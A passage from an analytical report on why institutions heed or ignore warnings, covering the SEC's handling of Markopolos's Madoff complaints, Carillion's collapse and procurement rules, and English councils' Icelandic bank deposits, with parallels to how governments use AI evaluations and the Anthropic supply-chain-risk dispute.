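On 10 November 2005, the SEC examiner Peter Lamore told colleagues that he thought Markopolos wanted to make money by exposing the alleged fraud, was on "a fishing expedition", and understood Madoff's operations less well than the SEC did (*Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, 2005). Lamore said that an earlier message about a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him, but that he felt much better after reading the analysis.

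Markopolos did have an interest in a reward. But he explained in the covering email that the SEC paid rewards only in cases related to insider trading, which could include front-running. His submission, as quoted by Skinner (2008), acknowledged that he would get nothing if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which was his main claim.

Lamore's other reason for discounting the next complaint was circular. It relied on the SEC's supposedly better understanding of Madoff, which came from an examination that had not checked whether Madoff traded at all.

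Personal dislike also seems to have played a part. Time reports that Kotz found a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined to take his thick file on Madoff. Markopolos may not have helped himself by writing that very few people in the world had the mathematical background to manage such products, "but I am one of them". Forray finds it easy to see why some officials were inclined to dismiss him.

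A more respected complainant, a hedge fund manager who wrote in 2003, got little further. Examiners considered him highly credible and knew his firm was experienced and technically skilled, but they took more than six months to open an examination and then looked for the wrong offence. Credibility could get a complaint attention, but examiners still had to understand it.

### What makes a warning persuasive

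Scholars of conflict prevention have studied the same problem with many more senders of warnings. The central idea of Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2019) is that a warning is an attempt to persuade. The book compares warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and how three governments and three international organisations received them.

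Three things matter most for someone who has to send a warning.

The *sender's credibility* depends partly on their relationship with the recipient. Diplomats and intelligence analysts warn from inside a government, while journalists and charities warn from outside. Credibility probably matters more when recipients can't judge the content, as most theories of persuasion predict (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, *The Effects of Source Credibility*, 2010). If so, officials without expertise rely most on their impression of the sender, as Lamore did.

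The *form of the message* includes what it claims and how the sender delivers it. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, the book's theoretical chapter, distinguishes claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient should do. A warning may contain any mixture of these. Markopolos was strong on the first, but an SEC lawyer had to get through about 30 red flags, many of them technical. A single page might have worked better if it had asked the lawyer to request one day's options records from the NASD and explained what an empty reply would mean.

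The *receiver's readiness* covers what officials already believe, what else they are dealing with, and whether acting suits them politically. Christoph Meyer and his co-authors disagree with much of the earlier literature on this. Meyer told King's College London in *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that conventional accounts tend to blame decision-makers' lack of receptivity and political will. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that researchers have counted too many things as warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Meyer and Otto's article *How to warn* also treats the quality of the warning as part of the problem.

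The Madoff case supports them only in part. Markopolos could have written a clearer complaint, but the examiners understood the step-by-step argument in the 2004 emails well enough to be suspicious, and they still didn't finish the check. Making persuasion the standard is also risky, because a confident sender with good connections can be wrong, and Madoff himself was very persuasive.

### Buying someone else's judgement

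An office that can't judge a subject often relies on someone who can. A council treasurer who can't analyse a bank's accounts can look up its credit rating or check whether it is on an adviser's approved list, as English councils did before the Icelandic banks failed. The rating reduces a long analysis to a grade that any official can check against a rule. This is sensible for routine decisions, because employing bank analysts in every council would be wasteful.

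People who have to rely on someone else's judgement usually can't tell when it is wrong. It may, for example, answer a different question from the one they have in mind. Madoff mentioned his SEC examinations to win over doubtful investors, who were reassured by them but did not know that the SEC had mostly looked for front-running. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* suggests that the SEC's regulation of his brokerage may also have made people trust the unregulated investment business he ran beside it.

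Those being judged may also pay for the judgement, as companies pay their auditors and banks usually pay for their ratings. Two of the complaints about Madoff questioned whether his auditor was independent, and neither examination team looked into it. Judgements also go out of date, and a buyer learns of a change only if someone reads the update. When many bodies rely on the same rating, an error in it leads them all to make the same mistake at once.

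Buying an outside judgement can also make an office less willing to listen to critics. Once a bank has a good rating, a critic has to persuade officials that the rating agency is wrong, and officials who bought the rating because they lack expertise are badly placed to decide who is right.

### Three ways to get expertise

A public body can hire its own experts, who can recognise an unexpected warning and ask follow-up questions. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that half of the examination staff hold a relevant professional qualification within three years, and that applicants complete practical exercises before the SEC hired them. But experts are expensive, a small body may need one only occasionally, and experts tend to look for what they know. The Washington team had expertise in front-running, so it looked for that. Senator Richard Shelby doubted that more money would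 help an agency that couldn't use the information it already had.

Several offices can instead share a central expert unit, which spreads the cost of scarce specialists and can notice when two teams are working on the same case. In August 2009, the SEC announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and weigh tips for the whole agency. This arrangement fails if the deciding office doesn't ask for help or rejects the answer. The SEC already employed people who knew how to verify an adviser's returns, but the Madoff teams didn't call them. The inspector general's office therefore recommended that someone outside the team review the plan for each such examination.

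Relying on an outside certifier is the cheapest choice and often the only one a small body can afford, but it has all the weaknesses of a purchased judgement. It works better when the outsider supplies a fact instead of a verdict. A buyer can't check an opinion on whether a bank is safe, but even a non-expert can use an answer about whether a firm holds particular shares, provided someone has explained beforehand what each answer would mean. The SEC's examinations office accepted a recommendation to verify a sample of trades with an independent third party.

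For most public bodies, the best of these options looks like a central unit that they *must* consult, together with at least one person in the deciding office who can understand its advice. Certifiers are fine for routine decisions, but a warning usually concerns something that routine checks have missed.

### Reading an AI evaluation

Many officials who read an AI risk evaluation are in the position of the SEC staff who read Markopolos's complaint. If they read that a model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, they have to know how hard the tasks were, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and what attackers could already do without the model.

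The prediction is that an AI evaluation written for specialists will lead a government to act only if the deciding office has its own specialists or trusts someone else's. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are both central expert units, so their influence depends largely on whether the departments with power to act consult and believe them.

Officials who can't assess a test will probably judge the tester instead, and every tester has a motive that someone can question. People can dismiss a developer's alarming result as advertising for a powerful model and its reassuring result as self-interest. They can accuse an independent group of exaggerating to attract funding. These suspicions are sometimes right, but officials without technical help have no good way to tell when.

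Officials may also ask for a pass mark or a certificate. That would make evaluations much easier to use, but a certificate covers only the dangers its designers thought to test. A government that relies on one may be slower to believe a report of a new danger.

The prediction would be wrong if an office with no specialists and no trusted adviser restricted a model because of a technical report. Such an office could still act on a simple message. The Brazilian mayors who learned that reminder letters raise tax payments didn't need a statistician to start sending them. A tester who wants a non-specialist office to act therefore has to explain more of what the results mean, by naming the harm, the people it would affect and the decision the office could make.

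## Permission to act: procurement rules and the Carillion contracts

On 10 July 2017 the British construction and services company Carillion set aside £845 million for losses on its contracts. Over the next six months it announced about £1.9 billion of new central government work, and on 15 January 2018 it went into liquidation. Officials had believed the July warning, but the public bodies awarding the work thought they had no legal ground to exclude the company.

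Carillion maintained prisons, military sites and schools, and built roads and hospitals. It had around 420 public contracts and was central government's sixth-largest supplier. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business, monitored it as one of 27 "strategic suppliers". A board of officials met every six weeks to rate each supplier from green to red, with a further "high risk" category above red.

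### What officials did with the warning

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, sets out the sequence of events in its *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018).

| Date | Carillion | The Cabinet Office |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Performed poorly on a defence maintenance contract | Moved its rating from green to amber |
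| March 2017 | Published accounts for 2016 showing a £147 million profit | Kept it at amber |
| 10 July 2017 | Issued its first profit warning; the chief executive resigned | Discussed a red rating on 18 July, began contingency planning on 20 July and confirmed red in September |
| 29 September | Raised its provision for losses to £1.05 billion | Asked public bodies for contingency plans |
| 17 November | Said it expected to breach the terms of its loans | Proposed the "high risk" rating on 29 November |
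| December | Argued against that rating | Dropped the proposal on 15 December |
| January 2018 | Asked for £223 million of support | Refused on 14 January |

The amber rating was about poor service, but there were also signs of money trouble before July. Investors were short selling Carillion's shares, betting that the price would fall. When the Cabinet Office asked why, Carillion blamed pessimism about the industry and said the investors overestimated its debt, though it also mentioned "adverse trends" in its working capital. Carillion was paying almost a third of its suppliers' invoices more than 60 days after the invoice date. The Cabinet Office couldn't verify Carillion's payment figures, so it depended on the company's own account, much as SEC staff had depended on Madoff's.

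Each strategic supplier has a Crown Representative, usually a part-time senior official with a commercial background, who deals with it on behalf of the whole government. Carillion had none from July to October 2017, partly because the Cabinet Office decided after the profit warning that the role needed someone who had restructured companies. The director responsible for all strategic suppliers filled in. The vacancy probably changed little, because officials held around 50 formal calls and meetings with Carillion after the warning, and individual departments, not the Crown Representative, managed the contracts.

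Contingency planning began quickly, ten days after the warning, but then slowed because nobody had a complete list of Carillion's public contracts and the Cabinet Office had to ask the company for one. Some bodies sent no plan until a minister wrote to them in December. In the end 26 bodies sent 65 plans, and only ten bodies estimated the cost. Still, when Carillion failed, its staff kept turning up for work and almost all services continued, although construction stopped on two hospitals. The National Audit Office put the government's loss on the liquidation at £148 million. Before the collapse, the Cabinet Office had roughly estimated £314 million to £374 million.

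So there was uptake. The warning changed how the government prepared for Carillion's failure, but it hardly changed who won contracts.

Secrecy rules may have contributed. From 14 September eight officials had the same access to Carillion's cash-flow forecasts as its main lenders, but could not share them with other departments. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, was extending Carillion's work that autumn, and the officials with the best evidence presumably couldn't show it the forecasts.

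### Why the buyers thought they could not refuse

The £1.9 billion came from three buyers. HS2 Ltd, the largest, is the state-owned company building a high-speed railway north from London.

| Buyer | Value | Timing | Spent before the collapse | Partners bound to step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | £182 million | Signed before 10 July, announced after | £4.1 million | Aramark |
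| HS2 Ltd | £1,340 million | Approved before 10 July, signed after | £10 million | Kier and Eiffage |
| Network Rail | £365 million | Agreed after 10 July, as extensions of existing contracts | £34.3 million | Powerlines, on two of the three extensions |

*Exclusion grounds* are the legal reasons for which a public buyer may or must refuse a supplier. Under *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, buyers had to exclude a company convicted of offences such as bribery or money laundering, or one that a court or official body had found to owe taxes. They could choose to exclude it on several other grounds, and four of these might conceivably have applied to Carillion:

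- *Insolvency.* The company had to be bankrupt already, or in a formal process such as winding up. Carillion met this condition on the day it collapsed.
- *Poor past performance.* The failings had to be significant or persistent, and to have led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. The problems behind an amber rating were not enough on their own.
- *Serious misrepresentation.* This covered false information supplied for the buyer's own checks on a bidder. In September the Cabinet Office told Carillion forcefully that it had not been open about its position, but that complaint concerned its dealings with government in general.
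- *Grave professional misconduct.* A buyer had to demonstrate it, and nobody had the evidence in 2017. Consultants hired by Carillion's lenders did find accounting practices that flattered its results, but their review was still a draft when the company failed, and the Cabinet Office had not seen it.

A poor risk rating was not a ground for refusing a supplier a contract. Even when a supplier was rated "high risk", departments were only asked to limit, where possible, the extra work they gave it under existing contracts. The rating that officials withheld in December therefore could not have stopped the HS2 contracts. Officials first proposed that rating after Network Rail had confirmed two of its extensions.

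Buyers could also require bidders to pass a test of financial strength, and turn down those that failed. Two days after Carillion's profit warning, HS2 hired consultants to rerun the tests from the bidding stage, and Carillion passed. But the tests used the latest published accounts, which predated the warning by four months. Those accounts showed net assets of £730 million, and Carillion had just announced £845 million of expected losses. Subtracting those losses from the net assets would have suggested, if crudely, that Carillion owed more than it owned. Its half-year accounts in September did show net liabilities of £405 million.

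HS2 could probably also have declined to sign, because a public buyer can usually abandon a competition before signing without excluding anyone, though this causes delay. "We had no grounds to disqualify" was a good answer to why HS2 did not exclude Carillion, but it did not cover this option.

The problem continued after Carillion. Critics complained that another company had won large public contracts despite a profit warning in July 2018, and the lawyer Powell (2019) then discussed excluding bidders over profit warnings. Defence contracts fell under separate regulations.

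### Why signing looked safe

HS2 and the Ministry of Defence signed contracts with joint ventures whose other partners had to finish the work if Carillion failed. Two of Network Rail's three contract extensions had the same protection.

Under the cost-loss rule, a buyer should refuse a contractor only if the expected cost of its failure exceeds the cost of refusing it. Suppose replacing the contractor would cost £30 million now and £40 million after a failure halfway through the job. Refusal then makes sense only if failure is more than 75% likely. If a partner must step in, the cost of a later failure might drop below £30 million, and then no probability of failure would justify refusing.

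Network Rail was in a similar position. It had just finished the design phase on two electrification projects, and changing contractor would have meant running a new procurement and repeating the design, which would have raised costs and caused delays. After Carillion collapsed, Network Rail followed its contingency plan and re-let the one contract on which Carillion had no partner.

Leeds City Council reduced its risk without excluding Carillion. In October 2017 it gave the company £4.1 million of work on a cycle route, on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed a payment to the council if Carillion became insolvent. The council could require this guarantee without having legal grounds to exclude the company.

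This reasoning is sound for one contract at a time, but it leaves out the effects on people outside the contract. Carillion's pension schemes had £2.6 billion of liabilities, 2,332 workers lost their jobs, and most creditors could expect to recover little. Amyas Morse, who led the National Audit Office, said that strategic suppliers create dependencies "beyond the scope of specific contracts", and that government should avoid creating such relationships with companies that are already weakened.

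It is less clear that refusing the new work would have spared those people. Carillion's customers had spent less than £50 million on it before the collapse, so it can't have added much to the losses directly. The awards more likely did harm by reassuring others. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2018), one MP defended them by arguing that denying Carillion contracts would have signalled to the market that it was going under, and put its other public work at risk. Ronnie Cowan, another MP, called this typical of the belief that Carillion was too big to fail, and asked what its suppliers must have thought as the contracts kept coming. Both could be right, since a refusal might have sunk the company sooner but left smaller debts to its suppliers.

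### The rating that officials did not use

Carillion argued similarly against the "high risk" rating in December. It said that the Cabinet Office was already watching it more closely than the rating required, that its staff were worried, that talks with lenders were going well, and that customers might withhold work if they found out. The board accepted that the rating would unnerve the lenders and could trigger the company's collapse.

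This was defensible on the merits. The rating would have added little new information and might have caused the harm it was meant to guard against. But the argument against the rating came from the company that stood to gain most from it, and that argument gets stronger as a supplier nears failure. If officials dare not give a failing company the top rating, the rating is of little use as a warning.

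The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, took a harsher view when it published the government's risk assessments in May 2018. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the papers showed "clear and compelling problems" and that the government had had the chance to deal with them, as Public Finance reported. In Building's *Watchdog MPs say collapse raises questions about government's relationship with suppliers*, her deputy, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the rating system "too slow and clunky" and said the markets had known Carillion was in trouble well before July.

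He has a point about speed, since the board took seven weeks to confirm the red rating. The claim about the markets is weaker, because short sellers are often wrong and in hindsight it is easy to pick out the ones who were right.

Global Construction Review's *Ministers ignored own warning system over Carillion* wrongly treats the HS2 contract as awarded to a company already rated red. The contract was awarded on 17 July, the day before the board first discussed a red rating. The Network Rail extensions in November did follow the red rating.

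The government argues that many of the deals predated the warning. This is true of the defence contracts, which made up about a tenth of the £1.9 billion. It is partly true of the HS2 contracts, about 70% of the total, which were approved before the warning but signed after it. It is not true of Network Rail's contracts, about a fifth.

### What the Procurement Act 2023 changed

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. It replaced four sets of regulations, including the 2015 and defence regulations, with a single exclusion regime and added new mandatory grounds for exclusion (Welsh Government, 2026).

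The Act now lets a buyer exclude a supplier that performed unsatisfactorily on an earlier public contract and failed to improve when given a proper opportunity, even if nobody terminated the contract or won damages. Carillion's record in prisons might have met that test. The Act also created *debarment*, which lets a minister put a supplier on a central published list after an investigation. Every public buyer then must or may exclude that supplier, depending on the reason for the listing, and no longer has to build its own case.

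But the insolvency ground still depends on an insolvency event, so a profit warning would not trigger it today. A buyer in HS2's position would have to rely on its financial tests, run with current figures. The government's early use of debarment also concerned past conduct. In February 2025 it said it would investigate seven organisations that the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire had criticised.

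There are reasons to keep the grounds for exclusion narrow. If officials could exclude bidders based on predictions, they could reject any company they disliked, and a rumour of insolvency could ruin a sound one.

### Could buying power carry AI evaluations?

Governments buy a lot of AI, so purchasing looks like a way to give evaluations influence without new regulation. In March 2026 the US testing centre CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help evaluate the performance, security and functionality of models on USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. The two will also develop guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. According to MeriTalk, CAISI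 will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

This gives buyers the help of expert testers, which the SEC lacked in its Madoff inquiries. But the announcement sets no minimum score for staying on the platform, and GSA describes the goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Tests for that purpose check whether a model does office work well and keeps data safe. A model could pass them all and still give outsiders real help with a cyberattack. The centre's guidance on *uplift*, the extra ability a model gives someone, is still a draft, open for comment until February 2027 according to NIST, so an agency that wanted to limit uplift in a contract today would have little official method to cite.

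The US government has already excluded a major AI supplier without a test result prompting it. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

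The department had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows that testing had little to do with the designation. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before use. The whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum, which did not explain why such testing would miss hidden flaws. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

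The law Lin applied defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, and that the company had been entitled to a hearing first. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to declare Anthropic essential to national security.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion, voting two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority found that the limits built into Claude and an unresolved contract dispute gave the department sufficient grounds to fear that Claude might fail the military in an operation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain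 risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings still stood in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

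The department's worry is reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations, and a commander would want to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar the company from other people's contracts.

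Comparing the Anthropic case with Carillion makes "we have no grounds" look less like a fixed obstacle. British buyers had a real financial warning about Carillion, but they found nothing on the list of grounds that let them act on it, so they signed. American officials who wanted Anthropic out as a supplier acted first and defended the legal basis afterwards. GSA said on the first day that it was suspending Anthropic's models from USAi, three weeks before it signed the testing agreement with CAISI. When officials say they lack the legal power to act, it helps to look at what they did in cases where they wanted the result more.

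It may also discourage developers from warning about their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that, based on its training and testing of Claude, the company thought the model unsafe for those two uses. A company that expects to lose business over such a statement has a reason to make fewer.

For procurement to enforce evaluation results, the buyer probably has to write a condition into the contract beforehand, such as "the supplier will fix, within 30 days, any safeguard that the centre breaks, or we may suspend use". Such a condition is more like the Leeds guarantee than an exclusion. It needs no finding of misconduct, and it uses current evidence, which HS2's financial tests did not. Without such terms, agencies will probably use evaluations to choose and configure models, and rarely drop a model because of a dangerous capability. If GSA removed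 a model from USAi because of one of the centre's findings, that would be evidence against this prediction.

Even then, buying power would cover only the government's own use. Other customers could still buy a model that an agency refused. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used on Anthropic's models in June 2026, can restrict those sales too.

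## Giving up returns: Icelandic bank deposits and Orange County

English councils could keep their money out of Icelandic banks without anyone's permission. Whenever a deposit matured, they could move it to a government account and lose only some interest. Their conduct in 2008 is therefore a fairly clean test of the fourth step, whether decision-makers think acting is worth what they would have to give up.

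Councils hold a lot of cash because they keep reserves and often collect taxes before their bills are due. In October 2008, 451 English authorities had more than £31 billion invested, earning about £1.8 billion a year, according to *The Treasurer* (2009), a magazine for finance professionals. All of them could look up the same bank ratings. The Audit Commission's report on the Icelandic deposits, *Risk and return* (March 2009), covered the authorities that lost nothing as well as those that lost money, which inquiries into disasters rarely do.

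### The same ratings, different responses

The main warning signs came from Fitch, an agency that grades how likely borrowers are to repay.

| 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | English authorities had more than £2 billion in Icelandic banks |
| April | Fitch put all the Icelandic banks on "negative watch", meaning that it might soon cut their ratings |
| May | The first cuts followed |
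| 30 September | Fitch cut the ratings to "adequate", below the level that councils' policies accepted |
| 1 to 3 October | Seven authorities deposited £32.8 million |
| 7 October | Glitnir and Landsbanki collapsed |

By then 56% of the authorities had either never used the Icelandic banks or had made no new deposits since October 2007. Another 18% had withdrawn all their money as deposits matured, while 127 authorities, or 28%, still had £954 million at risk. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some authorities that had stopped making deposits still had old ones.

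The Commission concluded that councils as a group had heeded the warning signs. That is a bit generous, because the 56% includes councils that never had any reason to use an Icelandic bank. The 44% that were still making deposits after October 2007 are a better group to judge by. About two in five of them (18 out of 44) got out completely before the collapse. Some of those probably just needed the cash, so the share that acted on the warnings may be lower, though this count also leaves out any council that heeded them before November 2007.

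The seven late depositors got the headlines, but their £32.8 million was only 3.4% of the money at risk. After Fitch's April notice, authorities made £564 million of new deposits, 59% of the total, that were not due back until after October (Cordon, 2009, *Councils deemed negligent over Iceland banks*).

Most of the other £390 million was probably locked in before April. Norfolk County Council, for example, said it made no further deposits once the banks were on watch, and that its losses came from long-term deposits with heavy penalties for early withdrawal (Gosling, *credit ratings agencies face examination*). A council in that position is one of the 127, but it may have done everything sensible after the warning.

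### What careful councils did differently

The Commission found that the best authorities weighed risk against reward explicitly, reviewed their policies regularly, had trained staff and interested councillors, and used many kinds of information. The list is rather general and arguably describes any well-run office. The last item is the most specific, since careful councils looked beyond the one rating their rules required them to check.

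The Audit Commission itself deposited £5 million with Landsbanki in April 2008 and £5 million with Heritable, a British bank that Landsbanki owned, in July. *Audit Commission defends Icelandic investments* (Dicken, 2008) noted that Fitch gave both banks its highest short-term rating, F1, at the time. But a short-term rating covers a borrower's ability to repay in the coming months, and Fitch's longer-term outlook for the banks was already negative.

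The Commission's internal auditors found that it had ignored that outlook and made deposits on a "rolling, routine basis" (Shifrin, 2008, *Audit watchdog ‘broke its own rules’*). It had also breached its own policy by lending to both a bank and that bank's subsidiary. The accountants KPMG, who reviewed the findings, thought the policy itself reasonable but not very sophisticated. The policy did not require anyone to pay extra attention when the news about a bank was bad.

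Michael O'Higgins, who chaired the Commission, said that no one had anticipated what happened. Few people foresaw the collapse of a whole country's banks, but a council did not need to foresee it to let a deposit lapse, and dozens had done so.

Careless councils also put too much in one place. Eighteen of the 127 had more money in the failed banks than in reserves. Icelandic deposits were only 3.1% of what English authorities had invested, so the sector was never in danger, but some councils could have been.

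### The seven authorities and their defence

Kent was the council that did not open its email. Butlers, the firm that advised it on deposits, had sent a warning about the Icelandic banks, and the next day Kent put about £3 million into Heritable. Kent Online's *KCC was warned about Icelandic bank* (2008) reports the findings of a review by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. The email had gone to only one person, and the deposit might not have gone ahead if someone had read it. The reviewers also noted that Butlers had met Kent's officials only days before without mentioning Icelandic banks. They recommended sending such information to more than one official, which is simple and would probably have worked.

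An unread email isn't evidence that Kent wanted the interest too much to give it up. But a Kent spokesman told Gosling that the council had decided around April to stop investing in these banks. If so, the email hardly matters, because the October deposit went against a decision that Kent had already made.

Kent's neighbour Shepway had no money in Iceland. Its principal accountant told a council committee that Butlers had informally warned Shepway about Icelandic banks in 2007, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Kent Council Financial Advisors warned Shepway that Iceland Investments were risky*. The party was in opposition on Kent council and was using the story against the council's leadership. The story still raises the question of whether Butlers gave all its clients the same warning. The firm declined to answer questions from Kent's scrutiny committee.

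The seven authorities gave three main replies to the Commission's charge of negligence, all reported in *‘Iceland seven’ angrily deny negligence claims* (Shifrin, 2009).

Havering said it had made its deposit 15 to 20 minutes before the alert reached it. If that is right, its officials missed the warning rather than ignored it, because they had relied on someone else to tell them about a public rating and the news came late.

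Some councils had already signed contracts to make the deposits. Phyllis Starkey, who chaired the parliamentary committee on local government, called this defence "rubbish" and said they should have weighed breaking a contract against lending to a bank about to fail. In principle she was right, because the damages would have been small compared with the £2 million at stake, but that is easier to see if one knows the bank is about to fail.

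The councils' sharpest reply was that the Commission was judging them with hindsight. Steve Bundred, the Commission's chief executive, said that the danger was widely known by 1 October. Yet the Commission had not been aware of possible problems until 6 October, according to its own review. Kent's finance lead, Nick Chard, added that the Commission had 18% of its deposits in Iceland, compared with Kent's 9%.

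This greatly weakens the claim that everyone knew. It has less effect on Bundred's other argument, that all seven had broken their own rules. A reviewer can establish a breach without knowing whether the banks survived, so that argument avoids the hindsight problem almost entirely. But the seven were not the only ones to break their own rules. The Commission had done so too, and an internal review at the London Borough of Barnet found that 89% of its deposits had breached its policy. The Commission left Barnet off its list because Barnet had deposited nothing after 30 September, so it seems to have picked the seven mainly because of when they made their deposits.

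The Commission dropped the word "negligent" under legal threat in June 2009 and conceded that the seven should have had a chance to respond before publication, but it kept the criticism. *Auditors forced to cut ‘negligent’ from Iceland investment verdicts* (Shifrin, 2009) quotes O'Higgins as saying that millions of pounds had been at risk "through negligence, carelessness or following an inappropriate policy". The Commission's head of research said that fighting the case would have wasted public money.

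### Advisers who said they gave no advice

Starkey's committee agreed with the Commission about the seven authorities but thought the problems went much wider (UK Parliament, *Committee report on local authority investment practices*, June 2009). Many councils had too little expertise of their own and relied on firms like Butlers.

Some of those firms told the MPs that they supplied only information about banks, not advice. The committee called that claim "misleading". If a council thinks it has bought a judgement and the firm thinks it has only passed on a list of ratings, nobody has judged the bank, which is worse than relying on a mediocre judgement.

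The committee also blamed the Audit Commission for failing to notice that councils' investments had become riskier, and for giving its auditors inadequate guidance. Shifrin's *Council deposits ‘not on risk radar’ before crisis* reported that the Commission had admitted to the MPs in February that councils' ability to manage their cash was not on its "risk radar" before the crisis. The MPs wanted better training, an audit committee in every authority, and shared expertise for the smaller ones, rather than restrictions on where councils could invest.

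### What the extra interest was worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an Icelandic bank paid half a percentage point a year more than a safe alternative. On £1 million deposited for three months, the extra interest is £1,000,000 × 0.5% × 0.25, or £1,250. Under the cost-loss rule, this is the cost of acting on the warning, and the deposit breaks even when the chance of failure times the loss equals £1,250.

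| Share of the deposit lost if the bank fails | Loss | Break-even chance of failure within three months |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | £1,000,000 | 0.125% |
| A fifth | £200,000 | 0.625% |
| A twentieth | £50,000 | 2.5% |

A council that expected to lose everything in a failure should therefore have decided against the deposit if it thought the chance of failure was more than 1 in 800. Hardly anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 2,000 by reading about a bank, which is a good reason to use a rule. A minimum credit rating amounts to a cost-loss calculation done in advance, so officials don't have to do one for each deposit.

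The rating alone might not have settled it, though. Companies in the grade that Fitch describes as adequate have historically defaulted at very roughly 0.2% a year, or 0.05% in three months, which is below every figure in the table. But these companies' ratings had just dropped sharply, and Iceland's government had announced the day before that it would take a 75% stake in Glitnir. An official who knew this should have put the risk far higher than the grade implied.

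The last row of the table is close to what happened. Councils in England and Wales had just under £1.05 billion in four failed banks, and by February 2014 they expected to recover just over £1 billion, according to the Local Government Association's *Council recoveries from Iceland to top £1 billion* (2014). Icelandic courts had given the councils priority over other creditors, and most councils then sold their remaining claims on Landsbanki at auction. More than a dozen authorities got back a final £5 million in October 2015, according to Public Finance's *Councils recover £5m lost in Iceland* (2015).

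According to Kent County Council's *Money deposited in Icelandic banks*, the council recovered £52.8 million on deposits of £50 million, some of which belonged to its pension fund and the fire service. Kent describes itself as the only one of 125 councils to recover everything.

The councils' critics in 2009 mostly cited a loss of nearly £1 billion, but the final loss was under £50 million before counting the delay. If a council gets £1 million back 5% short and four years late, and could have earned 1% a year elsewhere, the delay raises its loss to about 9% and lowers the break-even chance from 2.5% to 1.4%. Nobody could have relied on such a good recovery on 1 October 2008. Even in March 2009 it was unclear how much would come back, although the Local Government Association already expected most of it.

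The recovery doesn't make the deposits a good bet, either. At the peak, an extra half a percentage point of interest on £2 billion would have earned councils £10 million a year, so covering the final shortfall would have taken nearly five years.

### Were the councils chasing yield?

*Yield-chasing* means choosing an investment for its higher return while giving too little weight to the risk that explains the return. The evidence that it explains the Icelandic deposits is weaker than people often assume. Of the seven councils, one had not opened an email, another was using out-of-date information, and a third went over its own limit for a single bank. The Audit Commission renewed its deposits out of routine. PricewaterhouseCoopers suggested that Kent check whether it was taking risks in search of high returns, but Chard insisted that it had taken no unnecessary risks.

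Inattention probably explains the October deposits better than greed does. It is harder to blame inattention for the £564 million deposited after April, because those officials had months to notice the warnings. Interest was a substantial source of income, so a treasurer who chose the safest account would have had to explain a budget gap every year, whereas choosing a slightly riskier bank would usually have required no explanation.

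For a while after the collapse, councils became extremely cautious. In the spring and summer of 2009 they held between £12.4 billion and £15.2 billion a month in the Treasury's deposit facility, about 15 times as much as a year earlier, according to Public Finance. The facility paid around 0.25%. The Local Government Association forecast that councils' interest income would fall from £1.81 billion in 2007/08 to £438 million in 2009/10. Most of that fall came from the Bank of England cutting its main rate from 5% to 0.5%, so it doesn't measure how much income councils gave up by being cautious. But it left them with a large shortfall, and one adviser was already saying that the safest option was not sustainable.

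By the late 2010s some councils had turned to commercial property as another source of income. They spent an estimated £6.6 billion on it over three years, more than 14 times as much as in the previous three, and borrowed most of the money, according to WiredGov's *Government “blind” to “extreme risks” of investment by cash-strapped councils* (2020). MPs on the Public Accounts Committee thought the responsible government department could not see how exposed councils had become to a fall in the property market. The committee reported on the UK Parliament website that the government's auditors had to buy commercial data to find out.

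This looks much more like yield-chasing than the Icelandic deposits did. Councils were short of money, and ministers had encouraged them to earn more. The councils had learned to be careful with banks, but perhaps not with much else. Starkey had warned them in 2009 to stay alert to risks elsewhere and not to start seeing Iceland as a one-off.

### Orange County: a warning that lost an election

Few English voters knew or cared where their council kept its cash. But in Orange County, California, the high return on public money was a political achievement, and the man who warned about it was running for office.

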